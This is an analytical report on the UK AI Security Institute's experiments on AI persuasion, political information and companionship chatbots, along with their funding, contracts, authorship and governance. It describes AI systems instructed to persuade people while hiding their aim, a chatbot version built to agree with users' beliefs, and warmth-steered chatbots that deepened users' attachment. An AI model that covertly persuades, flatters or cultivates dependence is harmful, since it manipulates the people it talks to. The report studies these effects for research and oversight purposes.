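### Coaching the debaters and slowing down the AI

For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see how much each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's opinion. They could also see what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations. Afterwards, they wrote longer messages and made 54% more checkable factual claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point (−0.5 to 2.5), which is not statistically significant.

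The number of claims may explain why coaching helped so little. The reported increase implies that the debaters went from about 3 claims per conversation to 4.6, while the AI made about 37. The researchers plot persuasion against the logarithm of the number of claims, so that each doubling adds the same amount. On that assumption, the coaching should have closed only this much of the original 6.0-point gap:

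6.0 × ln(4.6/3) / ln(37/3) ≈ 1.0 point

This rough calculation matches the measured gain. To catch up with the AI by making more claims, the debaters would have needed about twelve times as many as they first made.

The other approach was to slow down the AI. It normally wrote 294 words per message and replied within a second, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. The researchers made the restricted version wait 92 seconds on average and aimed for 51 words per message. Because the models did not keep closely to a requested length, the team reset the target each day:

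next target = (*E* − *p* × *M*) / (1 − *p*)

Here *E* is the debaters' average length, *M* is the model's average so far, and *p* is the share of planned conversations already completed. For example, if *E* is 51 and the model has averaged 60 words over the first 40% of conversations, its next target is (51 − 24)/0.6, or 45 words. The messages averaged 55 words overall.

The restricted AI was as persuasive as the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points (−1.7 to 1.6), and 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted AI. The debaters therefore matched the AI only after they had hours of coaching and the AI had lost its advantage in speed and length.

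Hackenburg and colleagues attribute most of the AI's lead to the number of claims it could make. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, this number accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The restriction also had its largest effects on how strong participants found the arguments and how much they felt they had learned, and smaller effects on enjoyment and feeling understood. But as in the *Science* study, the researchers did not randomise the number of claims, and the restriction changed the delay, length and content of the messages together. Even the restricted AI made about 12 claims per conversation, more than twice as many as the coached debaters, but it was no more persuasive than they were, which fits the explanation badly. Long waits or short messages may have made it less persuasive for reasons unrelated to the number of claims.

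The chat software also limited the human persuaders. The team disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, and the humans could not type while waiting for a reply. A campaign worker who can paste in prepared answers would be faster, so the measured gap may be larger than it would be in some real settings. The canvassers also could not use their voices or facial expressions, and the authors acknowledge that people may be more persuasive in speech or face to face.

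The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether the other person suspected the persuader of lying (a correlation of 0.05). In the earlier *Science* study, false claims had not made an AI more persuasive.

### Professional fundraisers and the follow-up

The fourth experiment both compared AI with professionals and measured action. Its 18 canvassers came from AppcoUK, which had raised money for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. After a conversation with a canvasser or with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. This time the AI explained what individual donations achieve, a strategy the researchers had tested in the petition experiments, instead of following the general information strategy.

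Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21.3 percentage points of the bonus (16.6 to 26.0) and the canvassers by 6.6 (1.5 to 11.6), or about 21p and 7p per person. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an assessment for the research organisation Forethought, objects that the paper overstates this result because people may treat fractions of a pound very differently from real donations. The canvassers' record supports this objection. AppcoUK had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors, or about £36 each. Skill at persuading people to give £36 may be of little use when they can give at most £1, which they received a few minutes earlier.

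In September 2026, the researchers invited everyone back. 2,782 people from the three opinion experiments answered the policy questions again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9), too small to distinguish from zero. The AI was still 1.5 points ahead (0.5 to 2.4). Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after that experiment, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect on how much participants gave.

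The *Science* study found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month. In the follow-up, only about 14% remained, usually after ten months. The two studies differed in their participants, models and policy questions, so their figures can't be joined into a single curve of decline. The researchers also had not preregistered the follow-up. Even so, most of the change clearly disappears within months. The remaining 1.9 points could still matter in a close vote if a campaign reached enough people, and nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would keep the effect from fading.

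Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if AI were as persuasive in the world as in these studies, campaigns and intelligence agencies would already be using it with visible success, and that there is no evidence of this. The experiments cannot settle whether AI is as persuasive outside them, because the researchers paid participants to stay for a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues write that exposure may matter more than persuasiveness for mass influence.

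### Chatbots as a source of political information

In all these experiments, the AI was told to persuade. Since the general election of July 2024, the institute had also been studying a different case, voters who ask a chatbot about topics such as immigration policy. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) combined a national survey with randomised trials. *PNAS Nexus* published it in 2026.

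The 2025 preprint lists no university. Its nine authors gave their affiliations as the institute, the government's AI Policy Directorate, the Collective Intelligence Project and the AI company Anthropic, and they tested one of Anthropic's models. Three of them, Hackenburg, Kirk and Summerfield, list Oxford on other papers in the series.

The survey reached 2,499 adults in the four days after the election. Among people who used chatbots, 32% had asked one about current affairs or politics, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters. Of those who had asked, 89% found the answers useful and 87% found them accurate.

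AISI's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, a summary for the general public, describes the 13% as people seeking information "directly relevant to their electoral choice". But the survey question covered any British political issue or current affairs over the previous four weeks, so someone who asked a chatbot to explain a news story would also count. When asked separately which sources they had used to follow British politics, only 9% named chatbots, compared with 54% who named television. The survey shows that asking chatbots about politics and current affairs was already common in mid-2024, but not how many people relied on a chatbot when deciding how to vote.

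The trials involved 2,858 people. In the first, 1,147 participants rated their agreement with true and false statements on four topics: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19 policy. They then researched two of the topics, chosen at random, with either a chatbot or a search engine, and rated the statements again. The other two topics showed how much people's answers changed without research.

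Doing research made people believe true statements more and false ones less. This improvement was 0.26 (0.19 to 0.32) on the statistical model's scale, and the difference between chatbots and search engines was 0.02 (−0.09 to 0.13). Chatbot users took about 18 minutes, compared with about 20 for search engine users.

Luettgau and colleagues conclude that chatbots and search increased knowledge to the same extent, but the preprint's evidence for this is weaker than the conclusion suggests. Before the analysis, the researchers defined any difference between −0.05 and 0.05 as negligible. Two methods are usually considered practically equivalent only if the whole interval for the difference lies inside such a range. This interval extends beyond the range on both sides, and its upper end is half the size of the improvement from research itself. The researchers therefore found no sign that chatbots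 leave people worse informed than search does, but they could not rule out a modest difference in either direction.

A second trial with 1,711 people tested versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o with special instructions. One version agreed with whatever the person already believed, and another argued for a randomly chosen side. Neither changed belief in true and false statements more than the standard version did. This does not show that the persuasive version failed to persuade, because the trial measured whether people became better at telling true statements from false ones. If an AI pushes some people one way and others the opposite way, the two effects can cancel out in that average. The *Science* study, in which GPT-4o shifted opinions by almost nine points, measured movement towards the position that the AI argued for, so the two results do not necessarily conflict.

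The models in the trials were also less capable than later ones, and none of them searched the web. Many search engines now place an AI-written summary above their results. A voter in 2026 would therefore be choosing between two tools that are much more alike than those in the trials.

### Companionship and personal advice

The institute and Oxford have also studied relationships between people and chatbots. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, followed 3,534 British adults for a month. Of these, 2,028 talked to an AI every weekday for four weeks, and the other 1,506 talked to one only once. Two authors also listed affiliations with the company Mercor and the non-profit Meedan.

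The researchers adjusted an open model's internal calculations to make it warmer or colder towards the user, which gave them finer control than written instructions would. At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth conversation the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Over the month, participants became more likely to feel sad when conversations ended, especially with the warm versions. The researchers found no measurable benefit to participants' psychological or social health.

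*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) is a related study by researchers at the institute and the company Limbic AI, with no university affiliation. It had 2,302 participants. About three-quarters of those who discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o later said they had followed its advice. Two to three weeks afterwards, their well-being was no better than that of people who had chatted to it about hobbies.

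### What changed across the series

| Study | People | Responses or conversations | What the researchers measured | Longest follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion (*Science*) | 42,357 | 76,977 | Political opinions | 1 month |
| Political action | 14,779 | 17,950 | Opinions, signatures, small donations | Same session |
| Expert persuaders | 6,923 | 18,978 | Opinions, small donations | 10 months |
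| Political knowledge (trials) | 2,858 | 2,858 | Belief in true and false statements | Same session |
| Companionship | 3,534 | More than 37,000 | Appeal, attachment, well-being | 4 weeks |

None of the later experiments recruited as many people as the *Science* study. The expert study did not need as many, because the AI led the tournament winners, canvassers and debaters by four to six points. By the sample-size formula, detecting a four-point difference takes only about 240 people per group, if opinions vary as much as they did in the *Science* study. The team aimed for about 1,000 conversations with each kind of human persuader. The main difficulty was having skilled people online at the right moment, which the researchers solved by opening the experiment for four hours a day.

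The persuaders became much more varied, from a single type of AI system to panel workers, champion debaters and professional fundraisers, but the people they tried to persuade were British volunteers from Prolific in every persuasion experiment. Participants in the expert study had an average of 2.7 conversations each. The AI's lead held up when the researchers looked only at first sessions, so practice does not explain it. The series provides no direct evidence about people who would never join a survey panel, and it did not measure how anyone voted. The most a participant could give away was a £4 bonus plus £3 earned by clicking.

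## Public contracts and who pays for participants, computing and models

Researchers usually name their funders without saying how much each one paid. British government departments publish notices of the larger contracts they award, which provide some of the missing figures. The AI Security Institute's notices list agreements worth £6.62 million with Prolific, the panel company that recruited participants for the institute's persuasion experiments.

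### The contracts with Prolific

| Start | Value before VAT | How the department chose Prolific | Studies in the notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | £220,000 | Direct award | One human uplift study |
| January 2025 | £1.0 million, later £1.4 million | Two-stage competition | Human uplift studies; the May 2025 notice adds human impacts studies |
| August 2025 | £5.0 million | Two bids | About 20 uplift studies and 20–40 impacts studies |

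"Human uplift study" is the institute's contract term for a study of how much better people do a task with AI's help. A "human impacts study" is a study of how AI affects the people who use it, and this term better describes the persuasion experiments.

DSIT (2024) hired Prolific for just under seven weeks to support a single uplift study, without letting other companies bid. The official reason, given in the Department for Business, Energy & Industrial Strategy's *Human Uplift Study* notice, was that only Prolific could supply the service "owing to technical reasons".

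For the next contract, DSIT (2025) held a competition and chose Prolific two days after bidding closed. The January 2025 award notice mentioned only uplift studies. In May the department added £400,000, saying that studies already under way could not move to another supplier. DSIT's *Platform and Recruitment Support* (2025), the notice of that change, also covers impacts studies and lists both kinds of study as part of the original agreement. The department may therefore have left impacts studies out of the January summary, rather than added them to the contract later.

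The August 2025 contract is much larger. DSIT (2025) expected uplift studies to have 200 participants on average and to last about four hours. Most impacts studies would have about 1,000 people, but the number could range from 400 to 25,000, and tasks would take 10 to 90 minutes. The upper limit is close to the size of the largest experiment in the *Science* study, which had 29,560 responses.

These sums cover the whole institute, including research unrelated to persuasion. They are contract values, not records of spending, and the notices alone are not enough to assign them to particular papers. The department should be able to do so, because the January 2025 contract, DSIT's *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)* (2025), requires Prolific to send a monthly invoice with a detailed breakdown of what it has delivered.

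Contracts are hard to match to experiments by date. Hackenburg and colleagues began collecting data for the *Science* study on 4 December 2024, nine months after the first Prolific contract ended and seven weeks before the second began. At least those seven weeks must have been funded under some other arrangement. The study's second and third experiments took place during the second contract, and the petition and expert-persuader experiments all began after the August 2025 agreement. The contracts are therefore a likely source of payment for these later experiments, but the notices name no studies.

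### What a large sample costs

The main cost of recruiting participants is their time. If *n* people each take part for *t* hours at an hourly rate of *w*, and the panel company charges a fee of *f* on top, the bill is:

cost = *n* × *t* × *w* × (1 + *f*)

In the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants about £12 an hour. At that rate, a 20-minute session costs £4, which is £1 more than in the earlier illustration. Two groups of 25,000 people would cost £200,000 before fees, and two groups of 250 would cost £2,000. The January 2025 contract sets Prolific's fee as a percentage of participants' pay, but the published version omits the figure. A fee of 30%, chosen only as an example, would raise the two totals to £260,000 and £2,600.

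By the earlier estimates, showing that a conversation with GPT-4o changes opinions takes about 50 people per group, which at the same price comes to £400 for two groups. Detecting the small effect of personalisation takes about 20,400 per group, or £163,000, though the team spread that cost over its other comparisons.

At £4 each, the 76,977 responses in the *Science* study would have cost about £308,000 before fees, though this is a rough estimate because sessions varied in length. Most departmental research funds could not cover that amount, but a large research grant could, so a university team with such a grant could have bought a sample of this size.

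The same arithmetic suggests that participants' pay would use only a small part of the £5.0 million contract. At £12 an hour, 20 uplift studies of the expected size would cost £192,000 in participants' pay. Forty impacts studies with 1,000 people each would add £720,000, even if every session lasted 90 minutes. Together, these come to less than a fifth of the contract's value. The department may have planned for several very large experiments or for specialists who expect higher pay, or it may never spend the full amount.

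Experiments that measure what people do with money cost a little more. In the first petition experiment, the bonuses would have totalled about £15,000 if equal numbers of the 8,000 participants received each of the four amounts (50p, £1, £2 and £4). The clicking task could have added at most £24,000.

### Paying people to persuade

Human persuaders cost much more per hour than the people they try to persuade, as Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues report in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026).

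| Persuaders | Hourly pay | Paid preparation | Average bonus for performance against the AI, per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Prolific workers | £12 | None | None |
| Tournament winners | £24 | None | £86 |
| Debaters | £30 | 8 hours | £159 |
| Debaters after coaching | £30 | 16 hours, including the first 8 | £267 |
| Professional canvassers | £140 | None | None |

The top four in every group except the ordinary workers also won prizes of £1,000, £750, £500 and £250. The top 10% of ordinary workers received £10 each.

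A typical 14-minute conversation cost about £33 in pay for a canvasser and £2.80 for the participant. The canvassers had 1,995 conversations across two experiments. At typical lengths, these took about 400 hours and cost about £56,000 in canvassers' pay, not counting time spent waiting for a partner. The debaters' preparation and coaching add about £24,000, and the performance bonuses about £28,000. Together these come to about £108,000, compared with about £76,000 for all the study's participants at £4 per conversation. Neither figure includes the prizes or the selection tournament.

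This helps to explain why the expert study was smaller than the *Science* study. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited the largest samples that their schedule, budget and the number of people available on Prolific allowed. More money would not easily remove the last limit, because a panel company can invite only people who have joined its panel.

### Computing

For the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues took ten open models from the Llama and Qwen families and trained each on 100,000 example conversations. They used low-rank adaptation, which adjusts a small set of added values and leaves the original model unchanged. This needs far less computing than retraining the whole model.

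The largest model was demanding to run. Its 405 billion parameters take up about 810 gigabytes at the common size of two bytes each. That is several times the memory of one graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI models, so it has to be spread over many of them. The model also had to answer participants while they waited, and when used with the reward model, it had to write 12 possible replies each time.

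The team used Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol that DSIT funds through UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of British research. The state therefore paid for computing as well as participants, but the computing does not appear in the Prolific contracts.

University researchers can apply for time on the same machine. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* offers successful applicants in the UK up to 10,000 GPU hours, to use within three months, but no money. If one copy of the 405-billion-parameter model needed 16 GPUs, the full allowance would run it for 26 days. That might be enough for a short experiment, but it leaves little for training, testing or serving many participants at once.

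Larger allowances are harder to get for this kind of research. Isambard-AI's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* describes awards of 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU hours for work that fits the government's priorities for AI in science, such as materials, nuclear fusion and medical research. A study of political persuasion does not obviously qualify. Under UKRI's *AI open access call*, the leader of an academic project must be employed at lecturer level or above, so a doctoral student cannot lead one.

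These rules are recent and may differ from those in force when the team did its work in 2024 and 2025. Under them, a university group could probably have trained the smaller models on public computers without the institute, but would have found the largest one difficult. A group in the United States would have needed a British partner, its own machines or enough money to rent some.

### Which models the studies used

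How much a study depends on the institute is also affected by how the researchers got access to the models. Anyone with a suitable account can use many commercial models through an application programming interface (API), a paid connection that lets one program send text to another and receive a reply. The company that provides a model keeps it on its own computers and can change or withdraw it.

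In the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues accessed all the commercial models through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to models from many companies, and kept the companies' default settings. The OpenAI fine-tuning service that the *Science* team used for its reward model is also open to ordinary customers.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a study from outside the institute, had the same kind of access. It used Prolific participants and models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, including GPT-4.1 and Grok 4, which also appeared in the petition experiments.

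Open models give researchers more control because researchers can download them. The *Science* team needed that control to train Llama, and the companionship study required it because an ordinary API gives no access to a model's internal calculations. Universities can use these models too if they have the computers and engineers to run them.

The AI Security Institute has privileged access to more than unreleased models. For some security tests, Anthropic and OpenAI gave it tools and details of safeguards that they do not make public.

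Several agreements support this cooperation. In February 2025, the government signed a memorandum with Anthropic, mainly about using Claude in public services, according to IT Pro's *UK government signs up Anthropic to improve public services*. In July, DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) raised the possibility of a new programme for sharing technical information with the institute. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) makes the most specific promise, offering the institute "priority technical access" to the company's most advanced models. This agreement, which lasts 36 months, and the OpenAI one are both voluntary and have no legal force.

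The persuasion papers show no sign that the researchers needed privileged access. The models they list are either open or commercial products, and the *Science* team finished collecting data on 12 May 2025, before the OpenAI and Google DeepMind agreements existed. The team also relied on outside estimates of how much computing went into the commercial models, and for GPT-4.5 it cited public comments by people in the industry. The institute may have known more than it could publish, but the published analysis uses publicly available information.

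This kind of access also made the experiments less vulnerable to politics. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models, and that only new legislation could give it one. Kelly reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for testing even before the White House intervened in September 2026. Neither the refusal nor the intervention would have stopped an experiment on models already on sale.

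Future studies of AI's influence may depend more on AI companies. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) announced joint research in which Google DeepMind would share its models and data with the institute and publish some of the results with it. One topic is whether AI can harm people's well-being even when it follows their instructions correctly. If such a study used an unreleased model, other universities could not repeat it unless the company gave them access too.

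### Staff and money from outside government

Salaries can cost as much as participants. In 2026 the AI Security Institute advertised a six-month *Research Assistant* post in its Human Influence team at £65,000 to £75,000 a year. With the employer's pension contribution, the post would cost about £38,000 to £43,000, roughly as much as 10,000 sessions at £4 each. The institute also promised the team large computing budgets and credit for using commercial models. More senior posts at the institute pay up to £145,000, which many universities would struggle to match for an early-career researcher or engineer.

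Hackenburg and colleagues report that the *Science* study received government money from DSIT and was also funded by an early-career fellowship that Ben Tappin of the LSE held from the Leverhulme Trust, a research charity. The fellowship's reference number dates it to 2022, before the institute existed. The paper does not give either amount or explain how the team divided the costs. The expert study acknowledges the institute's support, and the petition paper lists no funder.

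Universities also contributed their employees' time, for technical work as well as for designing experiments and writing. Luke Hewitt of Stanford helped to train the models for the *Science* study, and Hause Lin of MIT helped to run them. If employing a senior academic costs £100,000 a year, one day a week of their time for a year is worth £20,000, equal to the cost of 5,000 sessions with participants. The funding statement does not give the value of such work or show whether the institute paid the universities for any of it. The Prolific contracts are therefore a better guide to what the government agreed to buy than to its share of each study's cost.

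## Authorship statements and who sets the questions

Public contracts show how much the government agreed to spend, but not who came up with an experiment or decided what it should measure. The main public evidence on that is a short list near the end of each paper, where the authors state who did what.

### Credit, funding and approval on the three persuasion papers

The three papers are the *Science* study of political opinions, the study of petitions and small donations, and the study of a contest between AI and expert humans.

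| | *Science* paper (2025) | Petition paper (April 2026) | Expert paper (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors listing only the institute | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Authors listing the institute and a university | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Authors listing only universities | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Universities | Oxford, LSE, Stanford, MIT, Cornell | Oxford, LSE, Stanford | Oxford, LSE, Stanford |
| Who conceived the project | Hackenburg, Tappin, Rand, Summerfield | Not listed separately | Hackenburg, with input from Tappin, Hewitt and Summerfield |
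| Who designed the experiments | The same four and Hewitt | All five authors | Hackenburg, with input from the same three |
| Who analysed the data | Hackenburg, Tappin, Hewitt | Hackenburg, Hewitt, Wagner | Hackenburg, with advice on methods from Hewitt and Tappin |
| Funding stated | DSIT; Leverhulme Trust fellowship | None | The institute |
| Bodies that approved the work | Oxford, MIT, the institute | The institute | Oxford, the institute |

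Hackenburg and colleagues divided the credit evenly in their *Science* paper. Four people conceived the study. Kobi Hackenburg and Christopher Summerfield listed both the institute and Oxford as affiliations, while Ben Tappin of the LSE and David Rand of MIT and Cornell listed only universities. Hackenburg and Tappin contributed equally as lead authors, and Rand and Summerfield shared the senior position. The three authors who listed only the institute did technical or support work, such as training and running the models, so everyone who helped design the experiments worked or studied at a university.

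The petition paper's list of author contributions has only a few broad categories. Hackenburg and colleagues report that all five authors "designed research", which could mean proposing the whole idea or suggesting changes to a questionnaire. Tappin was the only one of the five who did not list the institute as an affiliation.

Hackenburg and colleagues give one person much more of the credit in the expert paper. They state that Hackenburg conceived the project, designed and ran all four studies, and did the statistical analysis, with help or advice from others at each stage. Control may have moved towards the institute after the *Science* study. The list of contributions may also be more precise, since Hackenburg was already a lead author in 2025.

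### What the approvals cover

Ethics committees examine whether a study treats its participants acceptably, for example by obtaining their informed consent. They do not normally ask whether the researchers should have studied something else, so even three approvals are little evidence of who chose the research questions.

Approvals still matter for participants. An Oxford committee approved the *Science* and expert studies, and MIT's committee also approved the *Science* study, which had two MIT authors. For the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues name only the Research Assurance Board, the institute's internal body for approving studies on people.

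Those experiments arguably most needed an outside committee. The AI had instructions to hide its aim, and participants who signed a petition gave their real names and email addresses to a campaign organisation. The researchers explained the study to all participants afterwards and did not store the names. Four of the five authors had university affiliations, so a university committee may also have reviewed the work or agreed to rely on the institute's board. The paper mentions neither, so the only approval on record for these government experiments on political action came from inside the government.

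### People who belong to both sides

Dual affiliation means belonging to both a government institute and a university, and listing both on a paper. It lets an academic use the institute's money and work with its engineers without giving up a university career. But it also means that the government author and the academic author are often the same person. Hackenburg, lead author on all three papers, and Summerfield, a senior author, both belong to the institute and to Oxford.

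Joint authorship covers different relationships. Hackenburg was a doctoral student at Oxford, while Summerfield was in its Department of Experimental Psychology. The papers do not state who paid each person's salary or how they divided their time. Affiliations can also change from one paper to the next. Luke Hewitt listed both Stanford and the institute on the petition paper in April 2026, but only Stanford on the expert paper in June.

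All three papers give Hackenburg's Oxford email address for correspondence, so a reader could easily take them for government-supported Oxford research. But Hackenburg described the work to Falling Walls as research conducted at the institute. Hackenburg had also presented it to the British intelligence community and to policymakers across government.

Counting university names therefore overstates how much outsiders contributed. The number of designers who did not list the institute as an affiliation is more informative. It was three of five on the *Science* study (Tappin, Rand and Hewitt) and one of five on the petition study. On the expert study, two people who did not list the institute gave input to a designer who worked for it. Tappin is the only person in all three groups.

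### Questions that leave no trace

Even an accurate contribution list covers only the study that the team carried out. It omits questions that a manager rejected, that the team dropped after a pilot, or that nobody proposed because they seemed unlikely to win approval. It also omits anyone who influenced the work but is not an author, such as an official who asked for a different topic or commented on a draft. None of the three papers states whether officials outside the team had to approve the text before publication.

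Comparing the AI Security Institute's research agenda with its papers can reveal a few of the gaps. The agenda includes an experiment in which several people play a game. A "detective" tries to work out another player's gender from a typed conversation, while that player either tells the truth or lies. An AI can take either role, which lets researchers measure how well it deceives people and how well it detects deception. None of the three persuasion papers reports results from this game. Outsiders cannot tell whether the institute published them elsewhere, abandoned the study or is still working on it.

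### The institute's research agenda

The institute gives three main reasons for choosing a risk to study: it could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, the most advanced AI makes it worse, and a government-backed organisation is well placed to deal with it. The agenda also says that the programme has changed in response to "government and international priorities". The agenda's lists of future topics, including those on human influence, may grow after consultation with experts, with additions "informed by government priorities".

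The institute thus acknowledges that the government influences its choice of subjects. The agenda does not explain how this happens, for example whether ministers approve individual studies. The institute is close to ministers. The AI Security Institute's 2026 job advertisement *Research Engineer* promised "direct lines to No. 10", the Prime Minister's office.

The agenda dates from around spring 2025, when the trade association techUK (2025) also described the institute's priorities. By then, the team had nearly finished collecting data for the *Science* study, so the agenda is more useful for judging later studies. Two of its objectives match studies the institute later published, on relationships with chatbots and on advice about health, careers and relationships. Another objective was to study persuasion by systems that also use images or sound, but the petition and expert studies both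 used only text. The agenda doesn't mention petitions or contests with expert humans, though the institute says its list is not exhaustive.

The main questions about persuasion date back to the next steps that Hackenburg, Tappin and their university colleagues proposed in their 2024 preprint. The institute helped to fund that project, so it may have influenced the questions even then. Still, the public record better fits academics bringing their own programme to the institute than officials writing one for them.

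### The change of remit in February 2025

Ministers can nevertheless change what the institute works on. The technology secretary narrowed its description when he renamed it between the first and second experiments of the *Science* study. In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute "will not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech", which other parts of his department would deal with. He also said he had "instructed the Institute" to take a leading role in testing models from any country, and had set up a new team to study criminal uses of AI.

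The government presented this as continuity. In his statement to Parliament, Kyle said that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on". The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, also told the press that it had concentrated on security from the start (Fortune, 2025). But the government's 2023 introduction to the institute listed biased outputs among the effects of AI on society that it would examine. Security may always have been the main concern, but ministers removed a subject from the institute's remit.

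Critics also saw a real change. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies AI and data, was among those who objected in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

Persuasion stayed within the AI Security Institute's remit. In April 2026, the institute published work on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear, under the heading of human influence.

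However, the boundary between persuasion and the excluded subjects is not clear. For example, chatbots might argue more effectively for left-wing positions than for right-wing ones, or make more false claims for one side. Testing for this would be research on both persuasion and political bias. The *Science* team was well placed to do it, since its statements leaned left and right in equal numbers, but the paper's main text reports no such comparison. The omission may have nothing to do with Kyle's letter. The team had planned its three main questions around model size, training and strategy, and had begun collecting data before the change. Neither the letter nor the contribution list is enough to show whether the two are connected.

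### Rules on publishing research

A government that dislikes a result may try to delay or withhold it. Government Social Research's *Publication protocol*, which covers social research by or for British government departments, is meant to prevent this. It requires departments to publish the products of this research promptly and state clearly who is responsible for the release. They should also publish research protocols and analysis plans in advance, which is similar to the preregistration the persuasion researchers did anyway.

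The protocol applies to departments in England and Wales. The government encourages agencies and other arm's-length public bodies to follow it but does not require them to. While the institute was part of DSIT, a government department, its experiments on the public would seem to fall under the protocol. The three persuasion papers do not mention it. The institute has also said that it cannot publish all its methods and objectives, which suggests that it makes exceptions, at least for sensitive work.

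It is hard to check whether a department follows such rules without knowing how many studies it has carried out. *Missing Evidence* (2016), the report of an inquiry into delayed and unpublished government research, dealt only with work that departments had commissioned from outside, partly because nobody had counted the huge amount they did themselves. For the institute, the number of studies anticipated in the August 2025 contract with Prolific is a rough starting point. If far fewer papers appear in the years after the contract ends, outsiders will have reason to ask what happened to the rest.

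### Rules before elections

Elections also limit government researchers who study political opinion. The *General election guidance 2024* (2024) told civil servants to avoid any activity that could call their political impartiality into question. It also said that departments' work should not compete with the campaign for public attention. These rules took effect on 25 May, six weeks before the vote.

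University researchers have more freedom to comment. A reminder from the Science Media Centre, which helps journalists find scientific experts, quotes official guidance that the rules are "not about restricting commentary from independent sources, for example academics". The chair of the Economic and Social Research Council, a public funder of social science, said the council placed "no constraints" on university researchers, according to Research Professional News' *ESRC clarifies rules on making political comments* (2024).

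Someone with a dual affiliation could come under both sets of rules. The 2024 guidance applies the rules on political activity to anyone on secondment (a temporary transfer from another employer) to the civil service. An academic who joined the institute this way would still be restricted, even while holding a university post.

The restrictions can also affect experiments. The Department for Education (DfE) has published instructions for its own studies of people who use its services. According to DfE's *When this guidance applies*, the instructions cover both recruitment and the research itself, and apply before general elections and local elections in England. In the 2026 version, DfE tells staff to get a senior official's approval and to pause or change a study that is too risky.

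Those instructions do not bind the institute, but they show how another department interprets the same principles. The institute surveyed voters about chatbots in the four days after the July 2024 election, which was a sensible time to ask and avoided the campaign. By contrast, the third experiment in the *Science* study ran from April to 12 May 2025, a period that included local elections in many areas of England on 1 May. The experiment's balance between left and right would have been a good argument for letting it continue. The paper does not mention the elections or any special approval.

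The duty of impartiality may have had a larger effect on the choice of questions. Civil servants could hardly run an experiment in which an AI tried to win British votes for a real party. All three papers used policy questions, petitions or donations instead, and the expert paper leaves the choice of candidate to future research. No published document shows that anyone proposed a study of voting and had to drop it. But a university team would not face the same obstacle, so the institute's role may explain why the series does not study voting.

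### What academics on government contracts report

The best evidence on whether British departments try to influence research comes from a different kind of project, the evaluation of government policies. *Evaluation under contract* (LSE GV314 Group and Page, 2014) reports a survey of academics who had done this work. The group consisted of students on an undergraduate course at the LSE and their professor, Edward Page.

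The researchers found 215 reports that departments had commissioned since 2005 and noted the academic authors. They added names from university websites and emailed 357 people, of whom 204 (57%) replied. They also interviewed 22 researchers. Commercial consultants did not answer their early approaches, so the survey covers only academics.

It asked about three stages of the work, and whether the final report broadly supported the government's policy.

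| Stage | Situation | Share of respondents | Supportive reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the questions | Researchers alone | 27% | 23% |
| | Government alone | 45% | 50% |
| | Both together | 26% | 57% |
| Doing the research | About the right amount of contact with officials | 73% | 48% |
| | Too much contact | 17% | 40% |
| Drafting the report | Officials asked for no substantial changes | 46% | 46% |
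| | Officials asked for substantial changes | 52% | 45% |

The final figure combines researchers who made the changes, refused them or compromised, whom the survey reported as three separate groups. Pressure at the drafting stage was common, and respondents described officials who wanted results removed because they made a programme look bad. Yet researchers who received such requests were no more likely to produce a supportive report than those who did not. Many said they agreed to change the wording but not the substance.

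Who set the questions made much more difference. Reports were supportive about twice as often when the government set the questions as when the researchers did. The gap was 27 points, but the groups had only 80 and 43 people, so the 95% interval is wide, from about 10 to 44 points. One respondent said they were not allowed to compare a government scheme with a realistic control group, which made the experiment's result almost worthless. Another said officials had replaced the sample of case studies with one more sympathetic to the policy.

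When academics and officials set a project's questions together, the resulting reports were supportive at least as often as when officials set them alone. The joint arrangement is the closest to the institute's partnerships, so involving university researchers in the design may not protect a study from this kind of influence.

These figures do not prove that officials caused the difference. Departments may specify the questions closely for some kinds of policy and leave them open for others, and those policies may differ in how well they work. A report that supports a policy can also be correct. The LSE GV314 Group cautions that the more reassuring findings come from academics describing their own conduct, and that their reputations depend on appearing to resist pressure.

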